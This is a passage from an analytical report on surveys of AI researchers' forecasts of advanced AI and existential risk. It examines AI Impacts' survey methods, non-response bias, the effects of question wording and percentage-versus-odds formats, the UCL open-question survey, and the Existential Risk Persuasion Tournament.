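For questions about dates, each respondent supplied three pairs of a probability and a time, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The analysts fitted a gamma distribution to these three points, which is a smooth curve that starts at zero in the present and can extend far into the future. The curve gives that person's probability that AI will have reached the milestone by any given year. The analysts then averaged all the curves, year by year. The survey's forecast is the year in which this average passes 50%.

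The result may differ from a typical respondent's best guess. If one respondent gives high-level machine intelligence a 95% chance of arriving within 15 years and another gives it 5%, the averaged curve stands at 50% after 15 years. Yet neither of them thinks the chance is even by then, and the second may expect to wait a century. Averaging the two respondents' own 50% dates would give a different date. The anonymised data are public, and AI Impacts released the code for a reanalysis in December 2024, so anyone can try another method.

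The analysts also converted answers of "never" into 100 million years. They removed answers in which the probability fell over time, since an event cannot be less likely to have happened by 2050 than by 2040. About 7% of respondents gave such an answer at least once, which suggests that some misread the format or answered in a hurry.

### How the answers changed from 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the survey as a rerun of the previous two with almost identical questions, so the results are easier to compare across rounds than those of most surveys.

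| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals covered | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Extremely good outcome (median) | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad outcome (median) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Respondents who want AI safety research to have more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier over a fourteen-month period that included ChatGPT's launch. But for 15 of the 18 specific tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, respondents to the newer surveys predicted later dates.

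The median probability that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5% throughout, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. One possible reason is that 27% of the 738 respondents in 2022 quit before the end of the survey, compared with 5% in 2023. If people who found the questions alarmist quit more often, the 2022 figures would be too high. The larger set of conferences is a less likely explanation, because respondents from the old and new conferences had similar opinions.

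A mostly different team asked the question about long-run effects in a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors. Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 (20%) took part. Grace and colleagues report that the respondents' median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 2%, less than half of AI Impacts' 5%, though the survey drew on the same conferences and had a slightly higher response rate than the 2022 survey. The 5% is therefore a fair guide to the size of researchers' typical answer, but it isn't precise enough to support an argument that depends on the difference between 5% and 2%.

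### Worried optimists

In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Concern about very bad outcomes was also common among optimists. On the question about AI's long-run effects, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

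Those optimists make up about a third of all respondents (48% of 68%). In the whole sample, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so more than half of that group expected AI to turn out well on balance. Similarly, 59% of the net pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. A newspaper could truthfully report either that most AI researchers are optimistic about advanced AI or that most of them see a real chance of disaster.

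Respondents' tolerance for risk also shows in the speed of AI progress they preferred. AI Impacts asked what speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and about 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Without that survey's sampling frame and exact question, nobody can tell whether opinion has shifted since 2023.

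### What the silent 85% could do to the result

All these percentages describe the 15% of researchers who replied. Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 researchers, 150 reply, and 75 of those put the risk at 5% or more. The organiser reports a share of 50%. From the replies alone, the share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. It would be 7.5% (75 researchers) if none of the 850 who didn't reply would have given such a high answer, and 92.5% (925 researchers) if all of them would have.

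The general rule is short. Let *r* be the response rate, *p* the share of worried people among those who replied, and *q* the share among those who did not. The share among everyone invited is

*rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*

Since *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, the range of possible results is 1 − *r* wide, or 85 percentage points here. Inviting ten times as many researchers would not narrow the range if the same fraction replied.

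The table below shows how differently worried and unworried researchers would have to behave to produce the extremes, which helps in judging whether those extremes are plausible. "Worried" means giving the risk at least 5%. In every row, 15% of the researchers invited reply, and half of those who reply are worried.

| True share of worried researchers | Worried who reply | Unworried who reply |
|---|---|---|
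| 7.5% | 100% | 8% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 9% |
| 33% | 22.5% | 11% |
| 50% | 15% | 15% |
| 80% | 9% | 37.5% |
| 92.5% | 8% | 100% |

The true share of worried researchers could be as low as 7.5% only if every one of them answered the survey. Even a true share of 20% would require worried researchers to reply four times as often as the others. If they were twice as likely to reply, which would be a serious bias, the true share would be a third instead of half. Only a much larger bias could make concern about AI risk rare in the field.

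### Checks on who replied

For the bias to be enormous, people worried about AI would have to recognise that the survey was about their concerns. The vague invitation made this harder, but it gave the organisers' names and linked to earlier rounds, and some recipients will have known that AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community. In 2022 Grace had tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and MIRI, and found similar response rates for all of them. Grace cautions that this was an attempt to get more replies, not a careful experiment.

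People could also leave once they saw what the survey was about. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened it answered nothing. They could see at most three pages without answering, and only the third mentioned human extinction, so many probably left before reaching it. If all 492 left because they thought the risk was negligible, adding them to the 2,704 people who answered the question about long-run effects would reduce the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance from 58% to 49%. Of those who answered a first question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

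The remaining worry concerns the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey. Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and looked up what was publicly known about them. The two groups differed in several ways:

- Researchers working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common among respondents, though they made up only about a tenth of either group.
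- People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as researchers in general.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond.

Mitchell, who ignored her invitation as she generally ignores requests for work from strangers, suspected that such surveys attract junior people with fewer emails to answer. The result for citations broadly supports her, but there is little sign that who replies changes the survey's findings. Among respondents, neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on when they expected high-level machine intelligence, and seniority made little difference to how likely they thought extremely bad outcomes were. Giving more weight to respondents who had studied in Asia would make the results more alarming, because they expected advanced AI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

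Comparisons like these can reveal bias only in traits that the organisers can look up, such as age, employer and citation count. Two professors who match on all of these may hold opposite views on AI risk, and the worried one may be more willing to spend 16 minutes on the survey.

AI Impacts has a better check for this problem. It asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest in the subject, and this group should include nearly all the safety researchers and campaigners. Even if everyone in this group had given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so only from 58% to about 53%, and the median would still be at least 5%. The organisers also looked separately at respondents who had thought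 about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

Another of the survey's results makes it unlikely that campaigners against AI risk dominated the sample. Asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of respondents who were shown the question answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", which few such campaigners would say.

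People who had barely considered the question also gave a figure of 5%, which counts against the charge of bias because they have no stake in the answer. But a number they came up with in a few seconds is weak evidence about the risk itself. People who had thought more about AI risk gave somewhat higher probabilities. Thinking about the risk may have raised their estimates, or seeing the risk as high may have led them to think about it more. Field's results on familiarity with the safety literature have the same ambiguity.

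### Large samples and high response rates are not enough

AI Impacts no longer has the largest survey. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, draws on more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries and calls its survey the largest of its kind. AI Impacts puts the response rate of this survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, at 4%. By the formula above, an answer that half the respondents gave could then represent as few as 2% or as many as 98% of the people invited, a wider range than for AI Impacts' own survey. AI Impacts also says that outsiders cannot reconstruct how the team chose its survey population, and that the team excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. These criticisms come from a competitor, but the range follows arithmetically from the response rate.

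A response rate of 15% is low for a small survey but not for one with a very large invitation list. Grace and colleagues defend their rate by citing an analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median of 26%. Rates fell as invitation lists grew, and the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was around 10%.

A high response rate is worth little if the people surveyed chose to be there. Around 180 people attended a Harvard event on AI risk in March 2026, and 129 of them (72%) answered the questionnaire beforehand, almost five times AI Impacts' rate. The speaker was Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who based his talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Organisers had publicised the event to Harvard's arts and sciences faculty and to a bookshop's mailing list. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the event's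 moderator, Greg Kestin, analyses the answers of the 89 people who responded both before and after the talk. Their median answer rose from between 40% and 60% to between 60% and 80%.

The same study illustrates how much self-selection matters. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When a student association asked 273 Harvard undergraduates about the same statement in 2024, about 40% agreed. AI progressed for two years between the polls, and most of the audience were not students, but a gap of more than 50 points at the same university is far larger than most surveys' margins of error.

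The poll also showed how individuals' answers changed during the evening. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine moved up and none moved down. Among the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that an audience that has just listened to a persuasive speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Still, the newcomers' shift suggests that opinions formed with little thought can change a lot within an hour. That is a reason for caution about AI Impacts' respondents too, since many of them had given the subject no more thought than these newcomers.

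### Dietterich's refusal

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take one of these surveys in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will one day exist, which not every researcher accepts, and Dietterich thought that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents carefully analyze the risk, and he thought the money would be better spent on research that does.

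His refusal is an example of non-response that depends on opinion, which all the checks above are meant to rule out. How common such refusals are matters more than his eminence. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link for explaining why. Only 12 of the tens of thousands invited used it. Two of them said that, among other reasons, they wanted to prevent effects they expected from such research, namely support for slowing AI down and attention to long-term risks at the expense of more systemic problems. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their views, but doubts that the figure is so high. If it were, and if all of these people put the risk below 5%, the result in the worked example would fall from 50% to about 46%.

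The FAQ does not mention Dietterich by name, but it answers several of his points. To the criticism that the survey dwells on extinction, AI Impacts replies that half the respondents first rated their concern about more everyday dangers, such as misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control. It largely agrees that the forecasts lack careful analysis. Grace calls them rough estimates and does not present them as reliable, but argues that even careless guesses can refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that claim were true, the public would have good reason to feel reassured. Grace adds that governments rely on some guess about the future whenever they decide to speed up or restrain a technology. Since nobody has a precise model, the alternative to researchers' guesses is the guesses of politicians and officials.

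Dietterich's objection to the assumption about high-level machine intelligence can be tested against the results. Of the questions that mention extinction, only the one about long-run effects includes that assumption. The plainest one asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause extinction or severe disempowerment, without specifying what kind of AI will exist. If the assumption had inflated the answers, this question should have produced lower ones, but its median was the same 5% and its mean was higher. However, respondents saw the question with the assumption first, and some may still have been assuming it when they answered the plainer one.

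The objection about careful analysis is harder to answer. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the questions asked about human extinction without describing how AI would cause it. A respondent who answers "5%" may be thinking of an engineered virus, a war between automated armies or a machine that escapes its makers' control, and does not have to check whether any of these could kill everyone. Defenders can reply that naming one mechanism would have excluded all the others. That would be a good reason to ask both general and specific questions, but it does not make the general answers more carefully considered.

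Critics have also pointed to the survey's funders. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and AI Impacts has received money from other backers of effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Grace answers that this kind of work is easy to fund, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. Readers can check the 2023 results themselves, because AI Impacts registered its analysis plan in advance and published the full questionnaire and data. Any influence from the funders would be easier to find in the choice of subject than in the figures.

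What a survey asks about affects what it seems to show. The team at University College London (UCL) asked its respondents an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concluded that researchers are not especially concerned about an existential threat. AI Impacts asked for a probability and concluded that concern about extinction is widespread. Both conclusions can be accurate, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well name something else as the biggest worry. When AI Impacts gave its own respondents a list of eleven dangers, the spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

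## How the wording of a question changes the answer

In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents rated false information a substantial or extreme concern. When a University College London (UCL) team asked AI researchers to write down their single biggest worry, only about 9% of the answers mentioned misinformation. The surveys were eight months apart, but the gap probably comes from the questions, since AI Impacts' respondents could rate every item on a list as worrying and UCL's could name only one. Many conflicting figures on existential risk come from differences of this kind.

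### Probability, worry, salience and policy

A survey organiser can ask how probable an outcome is, how much it worries people, whether it comes to mind unprompted (its salience), or what anyone should do about it. A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others. For example, a researcher might worry equally about mass unemployment, which they think is likely but bearable, and extinction, which they think is unlikely but terrible. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may have rated a scenario as concerning because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

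Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polls the public, notes that open questions pick up threats that are "top of mind" and stop respondents from choosing a danger they had never considered until they saw it on a list. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, asked members of the public to name three possible causes of human extinction by 2100, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI. More would probably have chosen AI from a list that included it.

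Policy preferences depend on the available remedies as well as on the danger. Grace and colleagues showed some respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system may do exactly what people ask but not what they meant. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

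In a 2022 survey of computational linguists that Grace and colleagues cite, 36% of 327 respondents agreed it was "plausible" that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Two people who both put the chance at 5% could answer differently if only one of them considers 5% plausible, so the 36% cannot be converted into a probability.

### The extinction questions side by side

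The table compares AI Impacts' 2023 question about long-run effects with the three versions of its extinction question. The column names are shorthand.

| | Long-run | Plain | Loss of control | 100-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Cause | High-level machine intelligence | Future AI advances | Human inability to control advanced AI | Future AI advances |
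| Time limit | None | None | None | 100 years |
| Assumption | Such machines will exist | None | None | None |
| Answer format | 100% split among five outcomes | One percentage | One percentage | One percentage |
| Answers | 2,704 | 1,321 | 661 | 655 |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 9% | 16% | 19% | 14% |
| Gave at least 10% | 38% | 47% | 51% | 41% |

The loss-of-control question produced the highest answers, even though the outcome it describes cannot be more likely than the one in the plain question. If people lose control of AI and die out as a result, then AI advances have caused human extinction, so the plain question covers that case along with others, such as deliberate misuse. Random assignment should have given the groups similar views, so the likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. Luck may also have contributed, since chance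 alone could produce a four-point difference in the share giving at least 10% in groups of this size.

As expected, fewer respondents gave a probability of at least 10% when the question covered only the next 100 years, and the mean was two percentage points lower. The drop was small, which suggests that people who fear such a catastrophe expect most of the danger to come within a century.

The mean answer to the long-run question is much lower than the mean answer to the plain one, even though "extremely bad" is a wider category than extinction and respondents could assume that very advanced AI would exist. The answer format may explain the difference. When respondents split 100% among five outcomes, they can raise one only by lowering another, which isn't the case when they type a single percentage.

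None of the four questions is about extinction alone. AI Impacts added disempowerment to cover futures that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. A respondent who puts extinction at 1% and permanent disempowerment at 4% should answer 5%, and a headline about "a 5% chance of extinction" would overstate that person's estimate of extinction fivefold. AI Impacts lists this among the survey's main limitations and sees some evidence that literal extinction was only a small part of what respondents had in mind.

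### All tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

Wording had a larger effect on the forecasts of automation. According to the combined forecast of 1,714 respondents, there is a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. When AI Impacts asked 774 respondents the same about every *occupation*, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

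Occupations consist of tasks, so the automation of all occupations should come no later than the automation of all tasks. Respondents nevertheless predicted that it would come 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, so it is not specific to one sample.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in what respondents read. Only those asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those asked about occupations could allow for wars or economic collapse. The occupation group had also just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks"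 in general. People may also feel that a job is more than the tasks it contains.

Reading the forecast year off an averaged curve can widen the gap between two wordings. Where the curves are nearly flat, a modest difference in probability becomes a large difference in years. If two curves each rise by half a percentage point a year and one is ten points lower, the lower one reaches 50% twenty years later. The two forecasts are much closer at the early end, reaching a 10% chance in 2027 for automating all tasks and in 2037 for automating all occupations.

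Even reversing a question changes the date people forecast. AI Impacts gave half its respondents fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and asked for the probability that machines would do all tasks by then. It gave the other half fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. The forecast passed 50% after 34 years for respondents given years and after 17 for those given probabilities.

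### University College London's open question

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the UCL survey. The team collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI categories of arXiv, a website for sharing papers before publication. Those papers had 165,226 authors. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, to take the survey. It sent two reminders and offered no payment.

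People started 7,595 questionnaires and completed 5,318. The team analysed only the 4,260 completed questionnaires in which the respondent had ticked a consent form, which explains why a fifth were left out, an omission AI Impacts had criticised. The paper's response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started. The analysed answers amount to 4.3% of invitations, close to the figure AI Impacts gives. The invitation list was broader than AI Impacts' list of conference authors because it included scientists in other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involves AI.

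The open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", drew answers from 3,718 people. The team first tried to sort the answers with topic-modelling software, without success. A researcher then drew up 65 categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team discussed and refined them. After the full set had been sorted by hand, there were 51 categories, and each answer could fall under up to three. Ananya Karanam of the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, the main coder, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

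| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environment | 1.3% |
| Security | 1.2% |

Existential risk came sixteenth. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and worry mainly about how people use it. The result is good evidence that existential risk is not the first thing most researchers think of, but weaker evidence about how seriously they take it.

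The coders sorted the answers into 51 categories, so no single worry could dominate, and the ranking depends on how they defined the categories. They kept "existential risk" separate from "alignment and control", "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment". Together these five have up to 12% of the answers, more than malicious use, though that total may count some answers twice. A person who worries about controlling AI also need not be thinking of extinction. Merging categories would also raise worries about how people use AI, since nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

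Researchers can be concerned about a risk that few of their answers mention. Only 1.2% of answers concerned security and 0.9% concerned fraud, both smaller shares than existential risk received. But when the same researchers picked negative effects of AI from a list, cybercrime was among their top three.

In this survey, researchers who think artificial general intelligence is inevitable were more likely than those who do not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These may be different people within the group, but the result is a reason not to infer researchers' policy preferences from their worries.

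### How 3% and 5% can describe the same people

The UCL survey's 3% and AI Impacts' median of 5% look like rival measurements of the same thing. A hypothetical group of 100 researchers could produce both:

| Researchers | Probability of existential catastrophe | Biggest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | Existential risk |
| 52 | 5% | Misuse, misinformation or job losses |
| 45 | 1% | Bias, hype or privacy |

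When the researchers are ranked by the probability they give, the 50th and 51st both say 5%, so the median is 5%. Only 3% name existential risk as their biggest worry. The answers of the 52 in the middle row are consistent, because misuse is already doing harm and it is reasonable to worry more about that than about a disaster with a 5% chance of happening.

Either figure could be very different without changing the other. If those 52 people had put the probability at 20%, the median would have been 20%, and the share naming existential risk first could still have been 3%. Neither survey can therefore refute the other, and a reader needs both to learn what researchers think is likely and what is on their minds.

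### The case against asking for probabilities, and the defence

O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately did not ask for probabilities. They object that AI Impacts treated its respondents as forecasters with privileged access to knowledge about the future. They also think that asking for a probability masks the diversity and uncertainty among researchers and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. An open question about worries avoids the first problem, because respondents can say what worries them without claiming to know the future.

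The complaint about diversity is only partly right. The middle 90% of answers to AI Impacts' plain question ran from 0% to 70%, so the numbers show the disagreement clearly, but they don't show why respondents disagreed or whether a given respondent had thought hard about the answer or guessed.

Grace's defence, that governments act on guesses about the future anyway, resembles an argument in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger is an economist and a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts. He argues that people debating AI policy already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them, and that giving numbers lets others see where they disagree. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, points out that "AI risk is high" might mean 2% to one speaker and 40% to another.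 Karger compares such estimates to the surveys of economists' inflation forecasts that have run since the 1960s. The comparison is imperfect because people can check inflation forecasts against actual inflation and correct bad forecasters.

Estimates are comparable only if people answered the same question. Karger's team found that earlier estimates of AI risk covered outcomes ranging from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction. The team spent about six months writing definitions for its forecasting tournament, including about three pages on what counts as an existential catastrophe caused by AI. AI Impacts described the outcome to its respondents in a single sentence.

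National surveys such as the US Health and Retirement Study have long included questions about the chances of more ordinary future events, and Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) note that the answers have some predictive value despite known biases. But according to Karger, most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. Much less is known about how to ask people for small probabilities.

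### Percentages against odds

The Forecasting Research Institute ran into a serious problem with question wording when it surveyed 912 college graduates for its 2023 report on existential risks. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median probability of 2%. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. Respondents then filled in the X in "1-in-X".

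| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimated probability of extinction by AI was 600,000 times lower with the second method. The typical respondent asked this way considered extinction by AI a hundred times less likely than a given person being killed by lightning.

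The institute had changed both the format and the examples, so either could have affected the answers. People asked for a percentage may think of whole numbers from 1 to 99, while examples such as lightning deaths may draw them towards tiny numbers. An experimenter could separate the two effects by asking one group for odds without examples and another for percentages with examples (0.0003% for lightning). Some respondents may also have misread the scale. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers can take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number.

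People with a settled opinion would give roughly the same answer in either format, so the most likely explanation is that many of these graduates had no settled opinion and let the questionnaire guide their answers. The experiment does not show that the lower figure better reflects what they believed.

Whether AI researchers would do the same matters a great deal, because AI Impacts' figures all come from answers given as percentages. Grace and colleagues suggest that technical knowledge and quantitative training may make their respondents less prone to the effect. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one study that has found the effect. It also argues that if seeing other small probabilities lowered people's estimates, respondents who had thought more about advanced AI should have given lower figures, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher. This last argument is not strong, because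 people can think about AI for years without comparing its risks with other small probabilities, such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's introduction to its report, pointed out that even if the effect on experts were much weaker than on the graduates, a drop by a factor of 10,000 would still change their estimates completely. A median of 5% would become 1 in 200,000. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends giving a figure in several formats. An organiser could apply this simply by showing each respondent their answer as "5%, or 1 in 20" and letting them revise it.

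### Rounding to 1, 5 and 10%

People asked for a small probability tend to pick a round number, such as 1%, 5% or 10%. Someone who types 5% may have in mind anything from 3% to 7%, or just "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". In a large sample these errors may partly cancel out in the mean, but they make the median prone to jump from one round number to another.

A small change in responses can double the median. The median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10%, twice that of the plain question, yet the share of respondents who gave at least 10% was only four percentage points higher (51% compared with 47%). If few people answer 6%, 7%, 8% or 9%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the sample gives at least 10%.

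Sometimes the median stays the same even though the answers have changed. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean estimate for extremely bad outcomes fell, but the median did not. Reports that researchers' estimate "has not changed since 2016" are therefore misleading about the answers as a whole, although they are accurate about the median.

Rounding matters less at the bottom of the scale. A person who believes the risk is 1 in 100,000 will probably type 0% or 1%. AI Impacts accepts that many such entries may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but this barely affects the results. If a fifth of respondents typed 1% and meant almost zero, correcting their answers would lower the mean by 0.2 percentage points and leave a median of 5% unchanged. AI Impacts also argues that someone with a minuscule number in mind would be unlikely to answer 5%. This is convincing about rounding, but it does not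 account for the odds experiment, because a person may settle on 5% without ever having had a smaller number in mind.

Asking people to choose from ranges rounds their answers more coarsely than letting them type a number. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard audience chose from ranges such as 40–60%, while the AI researchers typed their own figures. A difference of a few points between the two groups would therefore have meant little, but their medians were about 45 points apart, far too much for the ranges alone to explain.

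### Findings that hold across wordings

More than half of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction or permanent disempowerment, whichever of the four questions they answered. Limiting the cause or the time period should only lower the answers, so AI Impacts infers that researchers' median estimate of the overall risk is at least 5%. The 5% finding holds when the question's outcome, cause or time limit changes, but nobody has tested whether it holds when people answer in odds instead of percentages. It is equally safe to say that existential risk is not the main worry of most AI researchers, since both UCL's open answers and AI Impacts' own ratings of concern support this.

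When the wording stays the same, changes in the forecasts between years are more reliable than the forecasts themselves. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Respondents given fixed years tend to give later forecasts, but even they put the 50% point for all tasks 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for the whole sample in 2022. Researchers expected advanced AI sooner in 2023 than they had in 2022, although the dates they gave depended heavily on how AI Impacts asked the question.

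The exact percentages are much less reliable. A decision that depends on whether the risk is 5% or 10% should not rest on these surveys, because adding one phrase to the question moved the median from one figure to the other. Many decisions would be the same at either figure, but few would be the same at 1 in 200,000, so the most useful next experiment would be to ask AI researchers for odds instead of percentages.

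## Expert panels that forecast, discuss and revise

Members of a forecasting panel have more time to think than respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey did. Half of those respondents finished the whole questionnaire within about 16 minutes, which left little time to form an opinion on human extinction. Panel members read one another's arguments and revise their estimates, and they usually write down their reasons. Some organisers also pay for accuracy, or question the same people repeatedly over several years.

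Each of these features fixes a weakness of the one-time survey. Written reasons show what kind of disaster someone who answers 5% has in mind, which readers can't tell from AI Impacts' figures. Asking the same people again makes changes easier to interpret, because the median may change between two separate surveys just because different people replied.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

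The best-known panel on these questions ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute took 169 people through four stages of forecasting and argument. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, biology, nuclear war, climate or existential risk in general. The experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, but also graduate students with a background in synthetic biology and generalists from think tanks.

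About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11%. The experts were therefore not a neutral sample of their professions. The tournament compared superforecasters, who had a record of accuracy, with experts who knew more about the subject and, in many cases, were already committed to it.

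Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and of experts, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts once more. The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. In 2022 they could not yet tell which forecasts about 2100 were correct, so on the distant questions they also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, which they could check immediately.

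The institute's 2023 report gives these final medians for the period up to 2100. "Catastrophe" means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

In the two AI rows, "experts" means AI specialists. Other writers often mix up the last two rows. Even in the 80,000 Hours interview, Ezra Karger first correctly gives 6% and 1% as the estimates for extinction from any source, but later recalls them as the estimates for AI.

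The experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe of any kind this century was about twice the superforecasters', but their estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Greater general pessimism among the experts therefore does not fully explain the disagreement.

### Why four months of argument changed so little

The organisers hoped the experts and superforecasters would converge. According to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction to reach good joint estimates. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views.

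This would be puzzling if the participants weighed all evidence by the rules of probability, because they should then take an opponent's stubbornness as a hint that the opponent knows something. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would never be embarrassed by the result. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These participants also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

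The pattern of extreme long-run forecasts can also be reasonable, because someone who expects dangerous AI around 2045 should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's forecasts is an error that the organisers could check, but people who misjudge how many others agree with them may still be right about AI. The lack of feedback affected both groups. A superforecaster who put extinction at 0.38% was no more likely to be shown to be wrong by 2025 than an expert who put it at 3%. On the 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

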